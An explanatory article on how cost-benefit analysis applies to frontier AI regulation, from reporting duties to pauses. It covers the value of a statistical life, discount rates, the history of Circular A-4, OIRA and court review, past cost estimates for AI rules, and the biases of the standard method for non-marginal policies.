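# Cost-benefit analysis of large-scale AI regulation and its distributional assumptions

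## What does a cost-benefit analysis of a regulation measure?

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by adding up, in money, the gains and losses of everyone it affects. US federal agencies have used it for decades to help decide which regulations to issue. Most of those regulations, such as limits on a pollutant or requirements for stronger car roofs, have small effects relative to the size of the economy. Legislators and AI companies have now proposed rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some would only require paperwork, but others could change how fast the economy grows, who receives the income and how likely a catastrophe is. Whether the usual method can handle a rule that large depends on which gains and losses the analyst counts and what the analyst assumes will stay the same.

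### Adding up what people would pay

A cost-benefit analysis adds up people's own valuations. A person's willingness to pay (WTP) is the most they would pay to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Their willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take to forgo a benefit or bear a harm. The two should be close for a cheap, ordinary good, but they can be far apart for a large one, and then it matters which one the analyst uses.

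Hemel (2024), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, sets out how the standard test combines these valuations. Each person has a "compensating variation" (CV): the sum that the person could pay into a common pot once the policy is in force and end up exactly as well off as without it. If y is a person's income and v the well-being that the person gets from it under a given policy, CV is the number that solves

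v(policy, y − CV) = v(no policy, y).

For someone who gains from a policy, the compensating variation (CV) is positive and equals the most they would pay to have the policy, called their willingness to pay (WTP). For someone who loses, it is negative, and its size is the least they would accept as compensation, called their willingness to accept (WTA). The analyst adds the CVs of everyone affected, and the policy passes the cost-benefit test if the total is above zero.

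Suppose a rule affects three people. Ana would pay up to $100 for it, Ben would pay up to $30, and Carl would need at least $90 to accept it. The net benefit is 100 + 30 − 90 = $40, so the rule passes. Because Carl loses, the rule alone is not a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If Ana and Ben paid Carl $90 between them, he would be no worse off than before and they would still be $40 ahead, so the rule and the payment together would be a Pareto improvement. The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that such a payment be possible, not that anyone make it.

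One objection is that a payment Carl never receives does nothing for him, and it is unclear why the mere possibility of it should matter morally. The economist Tibor Scitovsky identified a technical problem in 1941 when he showed that a move from A to B and the move back can both pass Kaldor's version of the test. This happens only when the move changes people's circumstances enough to alter what they would pay, so an analyst of car roofs can safely ignore it.

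Hemel argues that the sum of CVs measures neither a rule's effect on society's wealth nor its effect on welfare. When the benefits of a rule shrink as a person's income rises, earning more becomes slightly less rewarding, so people earn less and society loses some wealth. Economists call this the deadweight loss of redistribution. The sum leaves it out, so a rule can have a positive sum and still reduce total wealth. The sum also doesn't measure welfare, because it counts Ana's $100 as $100 whether she is a cleaner or a billionaire. An analyst can multiply each CV by a weight that is larger for poorer people. The White House budget office encouraged agencies to do this in 2023 but withdrew that guidance in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

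### Putting a value on small risks of death

Many safety rules slightly lower the chance of dying for a great many people. To enter this in the sum, analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided:

VSL = WTP for the cut in risk ÷ size of the cut.

The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 on average to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $5 million. The VSL is a rate per unit of risk. It doesn't measure the price any of them would put on their own life or what they would pay to escape certain death.

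Current official values are higher. The figures accompanying the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) list a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the method adjusts for inflation and real income growth. At $14.2 million, people would pay an average of $142 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death.

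### What a dollar is worth to richer people, and later

An extra dollar does less for someone who already has many. Economists usually write this down with the function

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1,

where c is a person's yearly consumption and u is the well-being, or "utility", that comes from it. The Greek letter η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility: how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. That value is the slope of the function, c^(−η). When consumption doubles, it halves if η is 1 (the logarithmic case) and falls to a quarter if η is 2. With η at 0 a dollar would be worth the same to everybody, which is in effect how the unweighted sum of CVs treats it.

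In this model η also determines risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. An even chance of living on $50,000 or $150,000 a year averages $100,000, but a person with η = 1 would value it the same as a sure $86,600, and a person with η = 2 the same as a sure $75,000.

Then there is time. Costs and benefits that arrive later count for less, and the analyst marks them down at a yearly discount rate r, so that an amount X in t years enters as X / (1 + r)^t. At 3%, a million dollars thirty years from now counts as about $412,000. One way to choose r is the Ramsey formula, after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

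r = δ + ηg,

where δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The derivation is short. Take a dollar from someone today and return it with interest next year. The loss today is c^(−η). Next year the person consumes c(1 + g), so each dollar returned is worth only (c(1 + g))^(−η), and the analyst divides this by 1 + δ because it comes later. Loss and gain balance when 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, and for small rates this is very nearly the formula above.

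The δ term discounts well-being only for coming later; someone with δ = 0 cares about well-being in the year 2100 as much as about well-being now. The ηg term reflects that if people will be richer later, an extra dollar will do them less good then. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, r is 3%. Raising η to 2 brings r to 5%. With η back at 1 and growth at 10%, r would be 11%, and the million dollars thirty years away would be worth about $44,000 today. Analysts of ordinary rules take g as given, but a rule that changes g also changes the right discount rate for judging that rule.

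### One rule from start to finish

Suppose twenty million people own a type of gas heater that occasionally leaks, and a regulator proposes to require an automatic shut-off valve. (All the figures except the value of a statistical life, or VSL, are invented.) Fitting the valves costs $150 million now, and inspections cost $8 million a year for ten years. The valve lowers each owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million, so on average two fewer people die each year. At a VSL of $14.2 million, each owner would be willing to pay $1.42 a year for that reduction in risk, or $28.4 million a year across all owners.

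| Present value, $ million | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the valves | 150 | 150 |
| Inspections | 68 | 56 |
| Total cost | 218 | 206 |
| Deaths avoided | 242 | 199 |
| Net benefit | +24 | −7 |

The rule passes at a 3% discount rate and fails at 7%, because most of the cost comes upfront and the lives are saved later. The result depends about as much on the VSL. At 3%, the rule passes only if the VSL is above roughly $12.8 million. Both columns hold the VSL constant for ten years, and letting it rise with incomes would slightly increase the rule's net benefits.

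The table is the same whoever pays. If the owners bear the cost, each pays $7.50 at the start and 40 cents a year after that, and the typical owner comes out slightly ahead at a 3% discount rate. If landlords pay and tenants get the safety benefit, the landlords lose, but the result of the Kaldor-Hicks test is the same.

### What the analyst took for granted

The arithmetic needed three assumptions:

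1. Prices, incomes and growth stay where they were.
2. A dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it.
3. The risks are small, and the analyst knows their probabilities.

For the heater valve, the assumption about prices and incomes is nearly exact. The US economy produces something like $30 trillion a year, and $150 million is about five millionths of that. This is too little to move wages, interest rates or growth, so the analyst can use their values from the world without the rule. The rule also won't make anyone noticeably poorer. An owner who lives on $50,000 a year and pays $7.90 in the first year values the next dollar almost exactly as before. Because the change is so small, multiplying the $7.90 by the value of a dollar understates the true loss of well-being by only about 0.016% with η = 2. If the owner lost half of their income, the same shortcut would capture only half of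 the true loss.

Counting every dollar alike is harder to defend, even for small rules. The usual defence is that legislatures can deal with distribution through taxes and transfers. Hemel describes two situations in which the unweighted sum would measure welfare at least as well as a direct welfare measure. In the first, the legislature has already set taxes and transfers so that a little more redistribution would do as much harm through lost earnings as good through fairer shares. A small shift in either direction then has approximately no effect on welfare. In the second, Congress offsets any shift that a regulation causes by adjusting taxes dollar for dollar, so the shift disappears in the long run. Hemel grants that both may strike some readers as implausible. The defence is also weaker for large shifts, because the argument from well-set taxes covers only small ones, and it is easier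 to believe that Congress could undo a shift of a few dollars per household than a change in the whole distribution of income.

The analyst can use the value of a statistical life (VSL) as a constant rate because the risks are small. When the reduction in risk is around 1 in 10 million, people would presumably pay about half as much for half the reduction. Applied to a one-in-ten risk of death, the same rate implies that each person would pay $1.42 million, which is more than most people own. The probabilities are also fairly easy to estimate, since the regulator can count past deaths from leaks. Heaters fail more or less independently, so a bad year means five or six deaths instead of the average two. Multiplying average deaths by a dollar value is good enough for risks like these, but much less clearly so for a hazard that would strike everyone at once and has never occurred.

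### Rules for frontier AI, by size

Two proposals from autumn 2026 cover most of the range between paperwork and prohibition. One is an outline for legislation by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The other is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

Reporting duties are the smallest. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei would have companies at or near the frontier assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and disclose serious incidents it causes. The direct cost is mostly staff time, and an analyst could treat it much like the heater valve.

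Under the same outline, a government body or authorised third parties would audit the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's. Their salaries are a minor cost, but the authorities could also stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that poses unacceptable risks. The total cost of an audit rule therefore stays small only as long as the models pass.

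Licensing bars a developer from deploying a system until an agency approves it. The Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval for advanced AI, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

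The main cost of a mandatory waiting period is time. According to Mynavi News, Amodei proposes that developers wait some 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve the next generation, and that a regulator be able to extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own code, design and training and build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. If a new generation takes six months and the whole 90 days is added to that, a developer would finish about four generations in three years instead of six. This is an upper bound on the slowdown from a 90-day wait, since other work could continue in the meantime. Some AI safety experts think the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,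 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The largest regulation is a pause. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. They would also ban superintelligence, which they define to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The House version generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, The Standard reports. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would have no fixed length, because it would depend on how fast a new department can hire staff and write rules. The bill is in committee in both chambers, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls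 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants it to slow down.

The order is only rough, because a waiting period that the regulator keeps extending, or a licence that it never grants, is in effect a pause.

### Which side of the ledger

The analyst compares the world with the rule to the world without it. Any good from AI that the rule prevents or delays is a cost of regulating, and any harm it prevents is a benefit. Amodei's essay gives examples of both. He expects AI to bring large gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, so if a rule holds these back, the analyst counts the loss as a cost, along with auditors' salaries. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the models, and the analyst counts whatever part of this harm the rule prevents as a benefit. He fears that authoritarian states might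 build powerful AI first, and that risk would be a further cost of an American pause. Sanders and Casar would try to reduce it through international agreements and export controls.

Both columns contain only differences. A treatment that arrives 90 days late costs 90 days of its benefits, and not the whole treatment. In the same way, the benefit of a safety rule depends on how far it lowers the chance of disaster. If p₀ is the probability of some catastrophe without the rule, p₁ the probability with it and L the loss in money, the simplest entry on the benefit side is

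(p₀ − p₁) × L.

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, so he objects to treating it as a roll of dice with fixed odds. The formula is consistent with this view because it counts only the change a rule makes to the probability of catastrophe. A rule that leaves the probability unchanged has no benefit in the formula, however high p₀ is, and a rule that greatly reduces growth can still pass if it lowers the probability enough. For the heater valve, the regulator could estimate both probabilities from accident records and engineering tests. There are no accident records for an AI catastrophe, so p₀ and p₁ have to come from judgement, and whether a waiting period or a pause passes can depend on the difference between two guesses.

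## How have governments costed AI rules so far?

In the United States, the agency that writes a regulation has to make those guesses first, then the White House reviews them, and a court may review them later if someone sues. This process has hardly begun for frontier AI. Governments have costed a reporting duty, rules on automated decisions and the EU's AI Act, and each time they had much firmer figures for the cost of paperwork than for the harm the rules might prevent.

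### Who has to do the analysis

Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, when President Clinton issued Executive Order 12866, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The order is still in force. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) reminded agencies that they may regulate only "upon a reasoned determination that benefits justify costs", unless a law prohibits that test.

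If the Commerce Department wanted to require safety tests for frontier models, its staff would draft the rule and a cost-benefit analysis and send both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office of roughly 50 people. OIRA checks that the draft fits the president's priorities and that the agency has adequately considered costs, benefits and alternatives, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*. It normally has 90 days to review a draft. The department would then publish the proposal, take public comments, revise the rule and send the final version through OIRA again.

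OIRA seldom blocks a rule outright. Agencies withdraw about 6% of their rules during review, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1%, according to figures that Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, published in 2022. OIRA and agency staff settle most disagreements by compromise.

Until 2025 the review didn't cover independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), over which the president has less direct control. An executive order of February 2025 brought them in, and Winston Taylor's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) reports that the SEC was submitting its proposals to OIRA by August 2026. If Congress put an independent commission in charge of regulating AI, the commission's rules would now have to pass White House review too.

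These requirements don't bind legislatures. Congress could pass the Sanders-Casar bill without any cost-benefit analysis, though the regulator created by the bill would presumably have to analyse its own rules. The federal order doesn't apply to state legislatures either, so New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813, all measures on advanced AI, needed no OIRA review.

Congress can also tell an agency not to weigh costs when it sets a standard. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets air pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The EPA still prepares a cost-benefit analysis for the White House, but it must set the standard the statute requires. An AI statute could work the same way, for example by requiring a regulator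 to keep some risk below a fixed level. Departments can also write exceptions into their own procedures. The Department of Transportation now requires either a cost-benefit analysis for a rule or a reasoned finding that the safety need makes one unwarranted, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

### Circular A-4, from 2003 to 2023 and back

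Agencies write these analyses using Circular A-4, a manual from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA. It sets many of the assumptions that analysts would otherwise choose. Under the 2003 version, agencies discount at both 3% and 7%, which is why the heater-valve table had those two columns. They also focus on effects on people in the United States and describe who gains and who loses separately from the total.

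OMB (2023) announced a thorough revision of Circular A-4 that November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the final version set the default discount rate at 2.0%, up from 1.7% in the draft, and that agencies could take a global point of view. Agencies could also use distributional weights.

The lower rate would have made little difference to the heater valve, raising its net benefit from $24 million at 3% to about $33 million. It matters much more for distant harms. Avoiding $1 million of damage thirty years from now is worth about $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. The benefits of an AI rule that imposes its costs now and prevents harms in the 2050s are therefore worth about four times as much at the 2023 rate of 2% as at the older 7% rate.

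The change in scope could matter even more. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if a disaster killed people evenly across the world, an analysis limited to Americans would miss about 96% of the deaths. The two approaches give nearly the same answer for car roofs.

The revised circular governed final rules for only six weeks. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the White House's *Regulatory Matters*. On 31 January 2025, President Trump told OMB's director in *Executive Order 14192* to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text, which the director did on 12 February. Trump also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* notes. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the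 1992 version of a related circular on federal programmes.

In December 2026, an agency would apparently have to use the 2003 version of Circular A-4. As of July, the White House list of memoranda had nothing newer on the circular. OIRA was still reviewing rules in late November, including an EPA rule on chemicals, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, thought early on that Trump might eventually replace Executive Order 12866 with something more favorable to deregulation.

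The return to the old text of Circular A-4 has not ended the debate about it. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) published his comments as one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, and he supports a revision with some caveats. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center go further on tax and transfer rules. They argue that the required analysis gives no useful guidance on these rules because it leaves out the distributional and fiscal goals behind them (quoted in Speck (2026), *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*). The analysis would have the same problem with an AI rule meant to spread the gains from automation.

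### A cap that counts only costs

Since 2025, a regulation can pass the cost-benefit test and still fail a separate test based on costs alone. Under Trump's order, an agency that issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from repeals must offset the new costs. From fiscal year 2026, OMB also limits the total costs each agency may add, and that limit can be negative, which requires the agency to reduce costs overall.

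Suppose an audit rule for frontier AI costs $500 million and prevents $2 billion of harm. Its net benefit is $1.5 billion, so it passes under Executive Order 12866. The agency still has to find $500 million of savings in its other regulations, and that amount would be the same if the rule prevented $200 billion of harm. An agency with few old rules to repeal, such as a newly created AI regulator, would struggle to find those savings.

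There are exceptions for rules that a law requires and for national security. Clark explains that to use the second, an agency must show in its analysis that the rule's main direct benefit is to national or homeland security. OIRA must also agree either that the rule qualifies for the legal exception that lets agencies skip public comment, or that applying the cap would be impracticable or against the public interest. A rule against AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons might well qualify, but a rule to prevent loss of control over a model is harder to classify.

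How much the cap constrains agencies is uncertain. Trump's first-term version was milder, requiring two repeals for each new rule. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that only one of five agencies it asked said that earlier cap had affected its regulatory agenda.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of certain air pollution rules while it looked for other techniques. According to Mondaq, it did so because the dollar figures suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. It still estimates the reductions in emissions. Regulators have decades of health data on air pollution but none on AI catastrophes. An agency that applied the EPA's reasoning to a frontier AI rule would therefore report the costs in dollars and the main benefit only in words.

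### What a court looks at

Anyone harmed by a final rule can usually find grounds to challenge it in court, and for most large rules someone does. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, so in practice the agency has to give a reason for each important choice in its analysis, such as the model or the discount rate. Judges have usually deferred to the agency when reasonable people could disagree about the choice.

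In 2018 Cass Sunstein, a law professor and former head of OIRA, gave examples of the limits on how agencies can value costs and benefits. An agency would need a strong justification to value a statistical life at $1 million or $30 million, or to discount costs but not benefits. In 2017 the EPA proposed to count only the damage that a ton of American carbon emissions does inside the United States, which cut its estimate of the damage per ton from about $40 to between $1 and $6. Sunstein thought the change might be defensible, but he considered it plainly arbitrary to propose it without an explanation.

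Courts are more lenient about benefits that nobody can measure. In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), an industry group complained that the commission had not quantified how much its data collection would help prevent a financial crisis. The appeals court in Washington replied that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Sunstein believes courts should uphold even a rule against financial crises costing $600 million without such a number, although he would advise the agency to work out how large the benefit must be to cover the cost. A frontier AI rule would be in much the same position.

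Agencies lose about 30% of the challenges to their rules in a typical administration. In Trump's first term they had lost nearly 90% by July 2019, according to one count that Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore cited in 2020. Courts decide few of these cases on the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. An AI rule may be more vulnerable to a challenge over the agency's legal authority. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Any agency that regulates frontier AI under an older law has to show that the law authorizes it to do so.

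### Three analyses of AI rules

Cost figures accompany the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 reporting rule, the California Privacy Protection Agency's 2024 assessment and the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The totals are not comparable because the rules are so different, but the omissions in each are instructive.

| Rule | Cost | Benefit in money | Benefit in words only |
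|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule | About 5,000 hours of staff time a year, all companies together | None | Better information for national defence |
| California's privacy, security and automated-decision rules | $3.5 billion in the first year | $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036 | More control over automated decisions |
| EU AI Act | €6,000–7,000 to comply and €3,000–7,500 for verification, per average high-risk system | No total | Safety, fundamental rights, trust |

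The American rule was the only one of the three aimed squarely at frontier AI. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or to run a very large computing cluster, would have reported to the department every quarter on their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The department thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year on reporting. At an assumed $150 an hour the whole rule would cost $750,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the $200 million at which an agency then had to produce a full analysis. (The threshold has since gone back to $100 million.)

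Counting hours is a sensible way to estimate the cost of a reporting duty, provided that the government keeps the information secret. A leak of a company's training plans could cost it far more money than 330 hours of work. The department did not try to value the benefit, which depends entirely on what officials do with the reports. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

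California's assessment is much more elaborate, because state law requires one for any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million. It estimated that some 52,000 businesses would pay an average of about $67,000 each in the first year. But the package of regulations also included cybersecurity audits, and the benefits in the table come from the cybercrime that better security would prevent. The assessment counted the cost of the rules on automated decisions, such as software that screens job applicants, but no monetary benefit from them. The package could therefore look excellent on these figures whether the AI rules were worthless or the best part of it.

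The agency later narrowed the automated-decision rules, and its estimate of their first-year cost fell from $834 million to $143 million. Because the agency had never put a dollar value on the benefits of those rules, narrowing them automatically improved the calculated balance, which left out any protection people lost.

For the AI Act, the Commission started from an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 and estimated the time needed to meet each requirement, such as keeping documentation and testing data. Compliance and verification together cost 5% to 9% of the system's price. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission judged that the benefits justified this but did not add them up in euros.

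Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost far higher in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), at €31 billion over five years, and expected AI investment to fall by almost 20%. He estimated that a small firm with €10 million in turnover could face costs of up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system, much of it for setting up a quality management system. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, of the research institute whose cost study Mueller had drawn on, objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Their study's highest figure, a 17% overhead, applied only to firms that met none of the requirements already, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

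That second point makes about a tenfold difference. If a tenth of AI investment goes into high-risk systems, and every firm starts from nothing, a 17% overhead on those systems is 1.7% of all AI investment. The other point is about the baseline. A manufacturer of medical devices already has a quality management system, so the AI Act doesn't cause that cost, while a young software company may have to build one from scratch. Laurer and his colleagues seem to be right on both points about what their numbers mean, but their reply doesn't settle what the Act costs, because neither side measured how many products firms would delay, move elsewhere or never start.

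The Commission assessed the amendments even less thoroughly. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, it proposed to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties, but it published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. Delaying a safety rule also has costs and benefits, because it saves compliance costs and forgoes the rule's benefits during the delay.

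### Could the review stop a frontier AI rule?

A 2024 investigation concluded that cost-benefit review was unlikely to stop frontier AI rules in the United States. It examined the worry that such review would work against AI regulation because compliance costs are easier to count than avoided catastrophes. The investigator read widely in the literature, spoke to a few administrative lawyers and followed a hypothetical rule through each stage at which it could be rejected because of its analysis.

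The investigator argued that politics generally prevails at OIRA. If the president's staff want a strict rule, a small office of civil servants won't prevent it on technical grounds. Most analyses are also too thin to be used against the rule they accompany, because agencies often write them after deciding what to do. The main evidence comes from Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn, who examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 (22%) quantified at least some costs and some benefits. The investigator guessed that fewer than 15% of regulations reach OIRA with a high-quality analysis. The exception is narrow technical rules, which OIRA commonly makes stricter or looser based on the numbers. In court, the lenient standard for unmeasurable benefits would protect an AI rule as it protected the financial rule.

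The 22% figure shows that agencies can issue a major rule even when a number is missing, but not how often they abandoned or softened a rule early on because their own economists disliked the figures. The investigator said they could not judge that stage at all, and gave no probability that lobbyists or other agencies would use the analysis to stop a rule. The claim that courts rarely examine the substance rested on two lawyers' firm impression, without exact numbers. Some judges might ignore precedent, and a new Trump administration might bring back cost caps.

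The caps did return, stricter than before. The argument about OIRA also depended on the White House wanting to regulate, and the present one mostly does not. A frontier AI rule proposed today would probably fail because the administration opposed it, and the cost-benefit analysis would provide a respectable justification. This conclusion differs somewhat from the investigator's, though it follows from the same premise that politics usually decides the outcome.

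Others think the process is too easy on regulation. Christopher DeMuth, who ran OIRA under President Reagan, wrote in 2020 that the office has moderated the agencies' tendency to overregulate. According to Trump's order, costs also build up across many regulations, memoranda and guidance documents, which a business has to piece together before it knows what to do. Estimating costs one rule at a time can miss that burden. Cecot and Hahn's finding also fits this view, since an analysis with no numbers may omit large costs as easily as large benefits.

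Cost estimates for AI rules are most likely to leave out delay. The Commerce Department counted hours spent on forms, and a pure reporting duty imposes few other costs. If officials could also have held up a training run until they were satisfied with a report, the estimate of 5,000 hours would have been far too low. This is a reason to count delay in rules that cause it, but not to add a standard percentage to the cost of every AI rule, since the rules costed so far differ so much.

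### Rules that nobody proposes

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, thinks the debate about methods misses the larger obstacle, which is that OIRA reviews what agencies send it but has very little say over what they choose to work on. The courts have very little say either, because a judge won't strike down a rule on the grounds that the agency could have done more good with a different one. If an agency ignores a risk, nobody has to write an analysis, so the decision to do nothing goes unexamined.

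Agencies have limited staff and money, and they respond to lawsuits, Congress, the White House, interest groups and the latest accident in the news. Livermore calls the idea that they always regulate as much as they can a caricature. If they did, purely reactive review would be harmless, because agencies would propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, and OIRA would only have to remove the bad ones. Reactive review works tolerably well in an established field such as car safety, where an agency has a clear mandate and a long habit of writing rules, but no such agency exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

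Livermore accepts that the methods have faults too. Discounting can shrink a distant disaster to almost nothing, and adding up the value of a statistical life for everyone alive leaves out people who would have lived later. But better methods only help once some other process has put a risk on an agency's agenda. He also believes the government could act now against advanced AI, pandemics and asteroids in ways that would pass a cost-benefit test with existing methods. For AI this is still only a judgement, since none of the three analyses above includes a figure for catastrophic harm avoided.

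He proposes a regular review, led by OIRA with other agencies, to look for such steps. The public would have at least one chance to suggest risks and responses. The reviewers could recommend regulations, research subsidies, new laws or changes to the cost-benefit guidance itself. The first review would be a large effort to work through the backlog, and smaller updates would follow.

OIRA has set two partial precedents. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to act where it judged that benefits exceeded costs, and under Barack Obama, it had them search their existing rules for ones worth revising. Both led to some useful changes, but the prompt letters could also press agencies to deregulate, and the Obama review largely produced cost savings. Livermore warns that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money from Congress.

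But more staff would not make OIRA independent of the president. Because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, agencies are unlikely to draft a licensing rule for OIRA to review. Executive Order 12866 did not require the administration to compare the costs and benefits of ruling out licensing, because it applies to agency regulations, not to presidential orders.

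## When is an AI regulation too large for the standard method?

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a waiting period or a pause could reach the wrong conclusion even if the agency's figures were perfect. Economists call a policy marginal if, like the heater-valve rule, it is too small to change prices, incomes or growth appreciably. A non-marginal policy does change them, so the analyst has to choose between incomes with the policy and incomes without it, and that choice can decide whether the policy passes.

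### The term that the standard method drops

In a 1972 manual on project evaluation, the economists Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen said that the standard method might not work for large projects. They asked whether using it anyway would cause "serious errors". *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) tried to estimate how serious those errors would be.

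Let c be what the average person would consume in some year without the project, and let Δ be the amount by which the project changes it. The standard method multiplies Δ by u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption on the old path. (Discounting with the Ramsey formula does this automatically.) The true effect on well-being is the difference between two totals, u(c + Δ) and u(c). A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by a series of simpler terms, shows how far apart the two answers are:

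u(c + Δ) − u(c) = u′(c)Δ + ½u″(c)Δ² + …

The standard method keeps the first term on the right and drops the rest. If η is 0, utility is a straight line and there is nothing to drop. If η is 1, the dropped terms are

−½(Δ/c)² + ⅓(Δ/c)³ − …

and a project that raises consumption by 10% for one year looks about 5% better than it is. For other values of η the error is roughly η/2 times the percentage change in consumption.

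The squared term is negative whether Δ is a gain or a loss, because each extra dollar does less good than the one before. If the analyst uses marginal utility on the path without the project, the standard method therefore overstates gains and understates losses, which makes the project look better than it is. Using marginal utility on the path with the project reverses the bias. In either case, the estimate can have the wrong sign if the true value is closer to zero than the size of the bias. Analysts can check for this by calculating the estimate on both paths. If the project passes on both or fails on both, the verdict is right (at least within this model of well-being), although the dollar figure may still be badly off.

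### A climate target and a dam

Dietz and Hepburn first tested the method on a worldwide programme to hold carbon dioxide in the air at 420 parts per million, one and a half times the pre-industrial level, from 2005 to 2205. They used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, to compare the programme's true value with three standard estimates. The first estimate took its growth rates from the world without the programme, and the second took them from the world with it. The third, like many earlier studies, took them from an imaginary world in which climate change did no damage and cost nothing to prevent.

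With pure time preference at 1% a year and η at 0.5, the standard method was off by about $25 trillion, or roughly 30% of the programme's true value. At η = 1, a very common choice, the error was smaller in dollars but changed the conclusion. The programme was worth slightly more than it cost, but two of the three standard estimates were negative. The third, calculated on the path without the programme, was correctly positive. Above η = 1.5, the true value and all three estimates were negative. Dietz and Hepburn advise against relying heavily on small net values from a model this uncertain, and that caution also applies to their own result at η = 1.

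Part of the $25 trillion comes from the choice of unit. The true value here is the one-off sum today that would raise welfare as much as the programme does. With a sum that large, each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, so the sum has to be bigger than the same gain counted in marginal dollars.

Analysts often use a discount rate that ignores the project's own effect on growth, which may be a mistake. Of the 103 estimates of damage from carbon emissions that Richard Tol reviewed in 2005, 62 used such a rate. A US government working group did the same in 2010, though it could have used its models to calculate a consistent rate.

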